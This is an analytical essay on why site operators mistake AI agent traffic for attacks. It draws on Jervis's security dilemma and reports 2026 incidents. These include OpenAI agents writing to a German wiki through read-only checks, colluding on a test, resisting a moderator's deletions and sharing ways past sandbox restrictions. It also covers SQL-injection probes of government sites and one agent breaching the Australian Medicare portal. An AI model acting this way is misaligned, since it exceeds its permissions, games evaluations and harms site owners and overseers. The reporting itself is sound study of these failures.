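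An agent's statement of who it is and why it has come is a signal, but false identities are common enough on the web that site operators have learned to give it less weight. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper about how AI developers try to show good intentions, treats some signals as easier to fake than others. It gives the example of poisonous frogs, whose bright colours warn predators off. Harmless frogs that copy the colours get the same protection, but the warning becomes less reliable as their numbers grow.

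Signals that take little effort to send can still be credible between parties that meet repeatedly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dominant female baboon who grunts as she approaches a subordinate, to reassure her that she won't be attacked. Baboons in a troop see each other every day, so if the dominant female grunted and then attacked, the others would soon stop trusting her grunts. An assistant that visits a clinic's website once, from an address it shares with thousands of others, has no reputation there that a false signal could damage.

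Another way to make a signal credible is to require a sacrifice to send it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how a state with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, uses the example of a country that mobilises troops in a crisis. Mobilising is expensive, so it shows that the country cares about the outcome. It also puts the country in a better position to fight, which changes its incentives. As *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* points out, a sacrifice helps only if honest senders can bear it. On the web, honest agents are currently the ones penalised, since an agent loses access by declaring itself as AI and mostly regains it by posing as a browser.

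Behaviour under strain looks like a better index. A fleet that slows down when a site slows down is very unlikely to be trying to take the site down, because slowing down would end the attack. This would not rule out spying, which needs little traffic, but it would answer the clinic contractor's question. However, agents and the software around them tend to retry harder when requests fail, so a harmless fleet can behave like an attacker just when the observer is looking most closely.

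### Which of Jervis's four worlds a website is in

Whether suspicion between harmless parties leads to trouble depends on their circumstances as well as on their psychology. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, identified two conditions that matter. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together they give four possible worlds:

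| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors and gain by striking first | A security dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states need no offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

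Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. Most of history looked more like a world in which these forces are hard to tell apart but defence is easier, so an observer can safely react slowly.

A small website such as the clinic's is in the doubly dangerous world. Its owner cannot tell a harmless fleet from an attacker by their requests, which may be identical, or by whether they disguise themselves, since both have reasons to. Attacking is also easier than defending, because page requests cost almost nothing to send, while the owner has to pay for enough capacity to answer them all. In that position, it makes sense to block suspicious traffic before investigating it.

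A large or well-prepared site has the same trouble telling visitors apart, but it has a stronger defence. The Australian benefits portal reached this position within weeks in 2020, when its operators expanded its capacity. Its visitors were still as hard to tell apart, but mistakes mattered much less. Extra capacity only protects against overload, however. It does not stop a group like GTG-1002, which wanted information, so a site can be safe from crowds and still be in the doubly dangerous world for spying.

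To reach the bottom row of the table, a site would need some feature that harmless agents have and attackers lack. Jervis mentions Woodrow Wilson's idea, before the United States entered the First World War, of arming merchant ships only with stern guns, so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight. An agent that provably could not exceed a certain rate of requests would be similar. A verified name would not be enough, because the site still wouldn't know what the agent is for.

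Doing more than a harmless purpose requires is also poor evidence of hostility, although people have long relied on it. According to Jervis, states pay special attention to actions that a peaceful state would have no reason to take. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His suspicion was correct, but the FCC's staff were wrong when they reasoned similarly about the automated hits that led to no comment. The inference is even weaker for AI agents, because a stuck agent often keeps trying without any purpose, innocent or hostile.

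The comparison between websites and states has limits. Jervis's states have no government above them, whereas websites and AI companies can go to court. Jervis also contrasts international politics with ordinary life, where someone who puts bars on their windows alarms only criminals. A site owner might say that a bot filter is like those bars, and that an honest visitor would have no reason to get around it.

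In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson similarly told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had anything to fear from the NATO treaty, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Jervis uses the exchange to show that people who think their own defences are obviously harmless will treat any objection as proof of guilt. Bot filters also block people's assistants, so evading a filter is weaker evidence of bad intent than the site's owner is likely to think.

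### The cost of being wrong

An observer who tends to be suspicious may still be acting sensibly. Jervis believed that statesmen more often imagine hostile plans than overlook real ones, but did not conclude that they should correct for this tendency. If a needless quarrel does much less harm than trusting an aggressor, a decision-maker may reasonably accept many needless quarrels to avoid one disaster.

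This can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a footprint is hostile, M the cost of missing a real attack and F the cost of a false alarm. If blocking stops an attack completely, it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If the observer treats the 200 steps as independent, the probability of an attack is 63%, and blocking is worthwhile even if a false alarm does up to 1.7 times as much harm as a missed attack. At 0.07%, blocking is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 1,400 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably not true for the clinic, since a missed attack would mean some hours without online booking, while a false alarm would shut out a thousand patients who want appointments. It might easily be true for a power station, so two observers can see the same log, agree on the probability and be right to act differently.

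Vulnerability matters in the same way between states, because an observer that can survive a mistake can wait for better evidence. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances in Europe because it could still stop an aggressor that had already shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear, so it had to react to every sign.

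The observer should also consider how quickly the harm would appear and whether anyone could undo it. Jervis notes that breaking a large transaction into small ones usually makes cooperation safer, because each side can check the other's behaviour after every step and loses little if the other cheats. That works against overload, because the page slows before it fails and recovers when the traffic stops, but not against theft of information. Each small step may look like a reason to trust the visitor more, and the victim cannot take back what a spy has copied. An observer with secrets to protect should therefore act at a lower probability of hostility than one who risks only an overloaded page.

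People who know about the security dilemma may also be too understanding and treat a real aggressor as merely frightened. Jervis thinks British leaders did this in the 1930s. They wanted to avoid another war caused by misunderstanding, and they responded to Hitler with a policy that would have suited a Germany with limited grievances. A site owner who has read about harmless fleets could make the same mistake with an attacker who also knows about them.

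Being right does not prove that an observer reasoned well. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each new German action into an existing belief just as Chamberlain did, and Jervis doubts that Churchill was any more open to contrary evidence. A contractor who blocks every burst of traffic from a data centre will catch some attackers, and may take each catch as proof of good judgement. The people whose assistants were turned away cannot easily correct that impression. They suffer much of the harm from a false alarm, while the contractor is more likely to be blamed for an attack that succeeds. The contractor therefore has a reason to block at a lower probability of attack than the clinic's patients would choose, even before anyone on the other side responds to the block.

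## Web research agents taken for intruders

In May and June 2026, AI agents looking up public facts left traces on an old programming wiki and on government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. Researchers, reporters and a prime minister later described some of this activity as hacking. Most of the steps were ordinary page requests, but some were not, and on one Australian portal an agent reached files not meant for the public.

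The clinic's contractor could only guess what the visitors wanted, but in these episodes outsiders eventually learned or worked out what the agents had been asked to do. The traces the agents left can therefore be compared with their tasks.

### The wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. TechSpot clarified that it is unrelated to German Wikipedia. People had edited it about 20 times in the ten years before AI agents started posting there. On 4 September, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It documents about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki.

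The agents were taking a timed test of web research. It usually had five linked questions on mundane subjects, such as how many cashiers hold a master's degree. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could do research but didn't know what the next question would be. After that, it had as little as 65 seconds for a question. With so little time, an agent benefits greatly if another agent has already posted the answer somewhere.

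OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not write to it, so it allowed requests that fetch a page and blocked requests that send data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the wiki's software, which is more than twenty years old, does not distinguish between the two, so an agent could save an edit with what looked like a request to read. This step-level check let through thousands of edits because each one was in the permitted form.

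The first successful edit came on 24 May. At first the agents posted lists of links that were useful for their tasks. According to Willison, a moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, more than one a minute, on a site that had been getting two a year. They asked each other for answers and pooled their results. On 19 June one of them noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ to delay its deletion. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

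The moderator could see far more than the clinic could. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The moderator could also read the agents' messages to each other. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. But anyone can sign up as "OpenAIResearcher", and a list of links on a neglected page looks just like spam. Deleting it was sensible whoever had posted it. A moderator who suspected coordination would also have been right, since these agents, unlike the clinic's assistants, were working together.

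Anyone may edit an open wiki, so the early lists of links were at worst a nuisance to the wiki, although they already broke OpenAI's rule. Agents that put material back after the moderator had deleted it were ignoring a refusal. Some went further by trying to exploit weaknesses in the wiki's software, posing as its moderators and sharing ways to get past OpenAI's network restrictions. An agent posted one such method on 20 June, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. The episode therefore belongs to the third of the four cases, in which most steps are harmless and some are not.

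The harm to the wiki seems to have been small, mainly hours of a volunteer's time. OpenAI also ended up with a test whose takers had been sharing answers.

DseWiki was one of several sites involved. Within days of the report, volunteers on a Discord server called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They searched for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the activity was unconfirmed. The volunteers could usually read what the agents had written but couldn't tell who was running them. The sites that Reuters listed include a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008 and the personal pages of two Polish tech workers. None of those owners answered the reporters' messages, and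 some may never have looked. An owner can't infer much from a few strange posts on a forgotten site, and outsiders had to compare many sites to see that the posts formed a single pattern.

### Was the wiki hacked?

People agreed on the facts but not on what to call the incident. Von Arx wrote of agents "hijacking websites", and Nolan also called it a hijacking. Willison called it an "accidental cyberattack". OpenAI preferred "wiki incident" and classed it as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. Von Arx and the other researchers were most careful with the word "collude", which they defined as cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend.

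Fortune (2026) contrasted the agents on the wiki with those that breached Hugging Face in July, which was clearly an intrusion. The Hugging Face agents had escaped from a sandbox before they attacked, while those on the wiki were authorised to use the web.

Much of the disagreement is about whose permission counts. The wiki's owner had left it open to posting, so posting there was not a break-in, though trying to exploit the software was an attempt at something close to one. OpenAI, however, had forbidden all 18,000 posts, so "hack" describes what the agents did to OpenAI's restrictions better than what they did to the wiki. "Hijack" seems fair for the week of 16 June, when the agents wrote nearly everything on the site and kept restoring pages that its moderator wanted gone.

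Observers further from the evidence tended to see the agents' behavior as more sinister. On the day the story broke, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the agents' assignment as probably a test of hacking ability. This was wrong but understandable, because agents told to hack are much more likely to discuss how to escape restrictions than agents told to look up wages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thought the absence of a hacking assignment was one of the most important things about the case, since it shows that the underlying task can be completely harmless.

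The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to write the entries in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on this incident, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), classes the edits as unauthorised control of a website and as harm to property, and dates them to spring 2024, two years too early. The entry carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but anyone who counts incidents from such a database will count this one as harm to property.

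### Three data providers and a link scanner

On 23 September, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published the report by Cable and colleagues on the agents that had used the link-scanning service urlquery.net to open pages they could not open themselves.

The earliest case that Cable and colleagues have much confidence in dates from 6 March. An agent was looking for statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages into plain text, and finally put a small program into a web address for urlquery.net to open. From mid-April the same technique appeared in thousands of requests. There is weaker evidence of similar searches, including some for theme park figures, as early as November 2025.

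Three times, the agents went from getting around their own limits to attacking someone else's site. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health data, on 20 and 21 June. Each time, the agents sent only a few requests designed to exploit security flaws, and Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any had worked. But the records are incomplete, and the agents could have made private scans or used other routes that left no public trace.

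These site owners had less information than the wiki's moderator. Visits through urlquery.net come from a security service, so the owners' logs would not have shown an AI company's address, let alone the question the agent was trying to answer. An owner who noticed the exploit attempts would have been right to block whoever was sending them but probably wrong to conclude that a person was trying to break in, so this is another example of the third case.

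Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the AIHW to the agents on DseWiki because the targets, methods and timing match. Most of the urlquery.net traffic also collapsed on the same day as the wiki edits, although similar activity continued as late as 16 September. They suggest that the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, going from simple lookups in November to creative detours in March and attacks in May. They say the evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. If they are right, agents could discover the same trick without reading about it on a message board, and a site owner could see matching attacks from agents that had never communicated.

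### School statistics and old divorces

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported more cases. These agents had used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request.

On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a site where the US Department of Education publishes civil rights data about schools. That is about twice the clinic's daily total, and an average of more than two requests a second over the day. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of research problems from Google. The question is which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18.

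The site uses numbers to stand for years, states and measures. An agent looking for the 2017–18 figures has to find out which number stands for that year, and the agents often did this by trying the numbers in order. An intruder mapping a database does the same, so this harmless step can look hostile.

The agents' next requests are harder to excuse. Over 40 seconds, they entered odd values for the state, including zero, a negative number, 999 and a blank. Cable and colleagues consider the purpose unclear. The agents might have been looking for a national total or testing how the site handled bad input. They then sent a request with a fragment of database code in place of the state's number, a standard way to test whether a site can be tricked into ignoring its own filters. The attempt failed, and a spokesperson for the department later reported no impact on its services.

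More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those combined year, measure and state in a way that fits the DeepSearchQA question. This was strong evidence of an innocent purpose, but only to somebody who knew the question. An administrator in Washington would have seen requests from a Portuguese archive repeatedly seeking the same few figures, followed by an attack.

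In a smaller case in Canada, agents made 899 requests to the collection search at Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attacks, all of which seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the activity to OpenAI, although the methods resemble those of its agents. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reported Canada's response that it had no indication of any compromise. The headline accurately describes the thirteen requests that carried attacks, but the other 886 were apparently ordinary searches for divorce records.

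Both of these episodes belong to the third case. The same report describes aggressive but lesser probing of sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and agencies in five states. Some requests broke the sites' published rules of use, so they were not benign either. Where the probing broke no rule and slowed nothing down, an observer who took it for an attack would have been mistaken, which is the first case. Governments publish a great many statistics, so agents that answer obscure factual questions will keep turning up at their sites. But a security official who saw one actor probing the White House and the Department of War within weeks would naturally suspect a foreign intelligence service. Cable and colleagues found no agent in any of these data that had obtained anything non-public.

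### The Medicare portal

In Australia one did. The AI Incident Database gives the date as 18 June and the task as research into public spending on medicines. An OpenAI agent was working on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a public site about Australia's universal health insurance scheme that Services Australia runs. (This is the same agency whose online portal had crashed under a crowd of benefit claimants in 2020.)

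According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), the agent kept encountering blocks on the information it was seeking. It looked for other ways in, found one, and then gained access to non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese knew of no wider compromise of the agency's network, though investigators were still working.

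The agent was entitled to read the public statistics, but not to access the files behind the blocks, and still less to leave files of its own. The agency's logs would presumably have shown refused requests followed by successful ones, and then new files on a server that the public should not have been able to change. Officials were correct to call this an intrusion, so misperception isn't needed to explain their reaction.

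The Medicare portal also belongs to the third case, which covers a wide range of outcomes. The worst steps seem to have achieved little or nothing against the wiki and the Department of Education's site, but they succeeded against the portal. The number of harmless steps that came before is relevant to judging the agent's purpose, but hardly affects an account of what it did.

### Three readings of the same month

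OpenAI, the outside researchers and the Australian government each judged these events by a different standard. OpenAI looked mainly at intention. "Our models took actions we did not intend," a spokesperson told ABC News. Cable and colleagues looked at technique and wrote of "malicious cyber activity", while stressing that the tasks were mundane. The government cared most about authority. Albanese said that the agent had "infiltrated" the portal and "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like".

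However, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). He also said a taskforce would look into whether OpenAI had broken Australian law.

They all found trespass, but none of them concluded that anybody had meant to harm Australia, so these were not hostile readings in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a government that believes it has found an enemy will try to deter it, while one that believes it has found a careless company will want an explanation, better controls and possibly a prosecution.

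Interpretations differ most directly over the agents' activity at the AIHW. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI decided this activity was not serious enough to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access". Cable and colleagues had found attempts to exploit security flaws on the institute's site and described them as part of the first reported instance of agents hacking a government.

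OpenAI and Cable and colleagues could both be right about the facts. If the agents tried to break in, failed, and left with only public data, they would be cleared if judged by what they obtained but not if judged by what they attempted. OpenAI had better evidence because it could read its agents' records, while Cable and colleagues had only the traces on a public scanning service. But OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the milder answer. What the agents attempted seems the better basis for deciding whether to tell a site's owner, because a failed attempt shows the owner which weakness an agent was looking for, and the next agent may find it.

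### What the delay did

OpenAI found the Medicare access in August, during a review of its models' misbehaviour that it began after the Hugging Face breach. It notified Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, by emailing a generic government inbox. The public learned of the Medicare breach on 23 September, when Albanese disclosed it in New York.

Much of the anger was about this sequence. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was also unacceptable. Marles thought the impact was minor but called the delay utterly unacceptable. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. According to Smalley and Greig, it accepted that it should have told the government when it first learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August. It had waited because it wanted to investigate and give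 a full account. It also promised that its chief strategy officer would appear before the Australian parliament, and said it had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned.

A site owner who hears early can preserve logs and check the server while the traces are fresh. A company in this position does have a reason to wait, because an early warning may be wrong, and a government that receives a wrong one may spend weeks hunting for damage that never happened. But the company can say plainly in the warning that the facts are uncertain. For twelve weeks, Services Australia had no account from OpenAI of who had been writing files to its internal server. If its staff had found the files themselves, they would have had good reason to suspect a criminal or a foreign state.

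Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited DseWiki on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The collusion.wiki researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and shut the activity down. Like the clinic's contractor, they inferred intent from a log, but in this case it was the intent of OpenAI's staff. Their evidence was stronger than the contractor's, because a sudden stop after edits on 26 of the previous 30 days is hard to explain by chance. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that story appeared, and Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had found out.

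By then the argument had moved from the wiki posts to OpenAI's silence about them. Mowshowitz called the silence a cover-up, pointing out that OpenAI had answered a letter from members of Congress on 31 August without mentioning the wiki, although one of their questions seemed to ask about such incidents. Willison found this accusation baffling because the evidence was on public websites. OpenAI's explanation was that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

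The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI still sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, though the Commission would not say when it had arrived. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. It had written to the Australian government six days earlier, and another week passed before the prime minister told the public about the breach.

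Late notice makes it more likely that the company was concealing something, and it should lower an observer's trust in the company's next explanation. It is poor evidence about what the agents were doing in June, because they had no part in the decision to delay. In public argument, people easily confused the company's conduct with the agents'. Smalley and Greig wrote that the Medicare portal contained private information, while Albanese had described a public-facing statistics site with nothing sensitive on it. A prompt and detailed notice in August might not have prevented that kind of confusion, but by late September every gap in the story looked like something OpenAI was hiding.

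### Scanning the whole internet

Computer scientists had faced a simpler version of this problem years before. To find out how many machines have a certain flaw, or how quickly their owners repair it, researchers send a small probe to every public address on the internet and count the replies. Attackers often begin with an identical probe. *ZMap*, published in 2013 by Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, described a tool that could scan the entire public address space from one computer in under 45 minutes. It also reported how people had reacted to about 200 such scans over a year.

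Responses came from 145 recipients of the probes, and most were civil. Some recipients saw the probes as hostile but assumed that the university was a victim too, and wrote to warn it that its machines might be infected. Fifteen responses were openly hostile and threatened legal action or a retaliatory attack. In two cases, someone retaliated with a flood of traffic.

Each scan touched billions of addresses, so 145 responses is very few. Most owners probably never noticed the probes among all the others they receive. Those who objected could write to the researchers, who explained what they were doing to everyone who asked and excluded 91 organisations and individuals, which removed about 0.1% of the address space from the scans. People who run scans later made practices like these into rules of conduct.

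These scans fit the first case almost exactly, since the probes were harmless both individually and in total, but some observers took them for reconnaissance. Suspicion of the 2026 agents was more reasonable. A scanner sends much the same small probe everywhere and does not try harder when a machine refuses to answer. The agents concentrated on the few sites that held their answers, and a refusal often triggered their worst behaviour. People who received a scan could also find those responsible and ask them to stop. When the moderator of DseWiki signalled the same wish by deleting pages, an agent responded by making a backup.

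## When agents' use of shared resources looks like an attack

Agents that never look for a security flaw can still alarm people by how much they use. Web servers, job queues and electricity grids all have limits, and anyone who hits a limit because of other users' demand may suspect that those users caused it deliberately.

### How ordinary page requests overload a server

As traffic approaches the most that a server can handle, delays grow slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second, and the server can handle an average of μ a second. As long as λ is below μ, the average time from request to answer is:

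average time = 1/(μ − λ) seconds

Suppose the clinic's server can handle ten page loads a second. The thousand assistants request 12,000 an hour, or 3.3 a second, so each load takes about 0.15 seconds. At nine requests a second, each load takes one second, and at 9.9 it takes ten. Above ten, the queue grows until requests start to time out. An attacker trying to take the booking page offline would only have to push traffic past the same point.

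People who run online museum and library collections know this pattern. As Weinberg explains in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, a jump to 40% has little effect on a site that normally uses 20% of its resources, but at 90% or 100% its servers can stop responding. One institution shared a chart showing its server load rise from under 25% to 100% during one hour. Staff restarted the server, but the load went straight back to 100% because the bots were still visiting. The bots were gone about twenty minutes later.

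Some requests also cost far more to answer than others. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that when Wikimedia has no stored copy of a page nearby, it has to send the page from a core data centre, which costs more. Crawlers request many such pages. Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, which implies that a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need the expensive route. Attackers trying to bypass a site's stored copies also request pages that nobody else wants, so a thorough crawler can easily resemble an attacker.

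Stored copies help even less when a visitor asks a site to do something, such as log them in or add an item to a basket. Zorz (2026) reports in *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* that the network company Akamai has seen AI crawlers send more of these requests, and that online shops received 44.8% of them in one 30-day analysis. Akamai did not say which actions the crawlers were taking.

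### What the affected sites measured

When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day. Many visitors also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Wikimedia's network should have coped, but Mueller and colleagues report that automated downloads had raised the bandwidth used for images and video by 50% since January 2024. Because bots had already used up much of the spare capacity before the surge, an engineer who looked only at that hour's traffic would have blamed the people watching the debate.

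In April 2025, 43 cultural institutions and hosting services answered Weinberg's survey. Traffic had recently increased at 39 of them; 27 of those blamed bots, and another seven thought bots might be responsible. One collection that normally had about 500 visits a day received around 10,000 in a day roughly once a month. The same spring, Shearer and Walk received survey responses from 66 repositories, which hold free copies of research papers, for *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (2025). More than 90% had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to respond, as Weinberg acknowledges, so neither survey shows how common the problem is.

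The Observatory finds the behaviour of these bots "indistinguishable" in many respects from a denial-of-service attack, but most of the institutions did not conclude that anyone was attacking them. "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," one told Weinberg, who attributes the disruption to indifference. The bots leave once they have finished copying, whereas an attacker would have a reason to stay. Their departure is good evidence about intent, but an institution gets that evidence only after its server has recovered.

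These surveys are mostly about crawlers that collect training data, and agents working for a user still account for little of the traffic. Pogorelec reports that two Meta crawlers sent half of the nearly 25 billion requests that DataDome counted as "AI agent traffic" in the third quarter of 2026. Agents that operate a browser sent 58.2 million in September, well under 1% of an average month's total. But that was up from 12.5 million in August, so sites could soon face large numbers of agents as well as crawlers.

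Agents may already have helped cause one outage. On 7 May 2026, automated queries overloaded the Wikidata Query Service, which lets the public search Wikimedia's free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the outage lasted almost four days. At its peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old.

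The engineers' notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) explain how the problem spread. The overloaded database began to refuse excess requests, including those from the program that supplies it with new facts. Its data went out of date, which triggered a safeguard that also slowed requests to the main Wikidata site. The engineers limited the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia projects, but the outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they found a scraper in the service's logs that the sample had missed. Once they restricted it, timeouts returned to their normal level.

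A sample of requests is a poor guide to what is straining a database, because a single query can keep it busy for a long time. In a sample of about one in 128 requests, ten thousand demanding queries would leave only about 78 entries, scattered among ordinary page views from every Wikimedia site. Someone looking at aggregate traffic may therefore miss the cause.

In October, Wikimedia announced that OpenAI's agents had visited millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, and that this was possibly tied to the outage (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). It has not said whether the agents were the scraper that its engineers missed. The service was also fragile because it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. If the agents had only made queries, this would be a case of individually harmless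 actions adding up to harm. However, Wikimedia also found unauthorised edits to a citation tool, which it believes the agents were trying to use as a relay for fetching other websites, so some of their actions were not harmless.

The oddest traffic from OpenAI's agents may have been at Vanderbilt University, where they requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. Fortune reports that the requests contained the agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with somebody's access key, and that the university's public statistics page displayed them all. A web administrator would have struggled to guess that the agents wanted crime figures.

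### Whom the defences shut out

Thirty-two of the institutions in Weinberg's survey were taking active measures against bots. They blocked individual addresses, whole regions or particular kinds of browser, or paid a company such as Cloudflare to filter their visitors. Blocking addresses works poorly when bots use hundreds of thousands of them and the traffic from each looks like one ordinary reader's. Many institutions hesitated to require a login, partly because it would put off the public they exist to serve.

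UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) notes that repositories' defences against AI bots have also impeded legitimate users, both people and machines. Most readers find a repository's papers through search engines, which rely on their own bots, so a repository that blocks those bots may lose its readers even if it stays online.

Similarly, when scrapers took down Wikimedia's query service in January 2026, an engineer hastily applied a block that also rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour, Novaknown recounts. The limits Wikimedia imposed during the May outage also caught legitimate users, and it later lifted those limits. Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that even a large company that wants to stay within such limits may not know how much traffic it sends, because several of its teams may be collecting the same data.

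Blocking data-centre addresses will also block a growing number of people's AI assistants. Meta's assistant Muse runs its browser in the cloud, and 99.3% of the requests in a sample of its traffic came from cloud and content-delivery networks. DataDome found that the traffic's daily pattern matched human use rather than a scheduled crawl, but a filter based only on addresses would not detect this.

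One Wikipedia editor, HaeB, argued that Wikimedia was partly responsible for its own problem. It had offered no bulk download of its images and videos for over a decade, so even a considerate company had to fetch them one by one. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia does provide in bulk, probably because their owners prefer a tool that works on every website. Both points seem fair. Wikimedia's rules at the time asked visitors to download media files at no more than 25 megabits per second. If the 144 million files average four megabytes each, a company that obeyed the limit would need nearly six years to copy them. A company that wants them sooner has a reason to spread its requests over many addresses, which makes it look even more like an attacker.

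### Agents competing for a place in a queue

When agents compete for a limited number of places, each has a reason to send requests more often than the others. Anthropic had a group of agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

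A standard model of contests in economics shows why this happens. Suppose that n agents want one place, which is worth V to each of them, and that every request costs its sender c. Each agent's chance of getting the place equals its share of all the requests. If every agent sends the number that is best for its own task, given what the others send, then:

total requests = V(n − 1)/(nc)

With many agents, the total number of requests is close to V/c, so cutting the cost of a request to a tenth produces ten times as many requests but no more places. The model would give Anthropic's ratio if a request cost about 1/20,500 of the value of a place. The agents may not have reasoned this way, but software requests cost almost nothing to send, so the incentive to flood the queue is strong.

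The patients' assistants could fall into the same race. If an assistant that checks every minute is more likely to get a cancelled appointment than one that checks every five minutes, the developers of slower assistants will hear complaints. All the assistants might then check more often, and the clinic would have no more appointments than before.

No one in Anthropic's experiment wanted to disable the queue, and checking each request separately would have found nothing wrong. But sending 30 requests a second is out of proportion to the task of submitting a job, so even one agent's series of requests was hardly benign. An administrator who saw the series would be right to stop the agent, though it would be a mistake to look for a saboteur.

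### The outage that exposed a break-in

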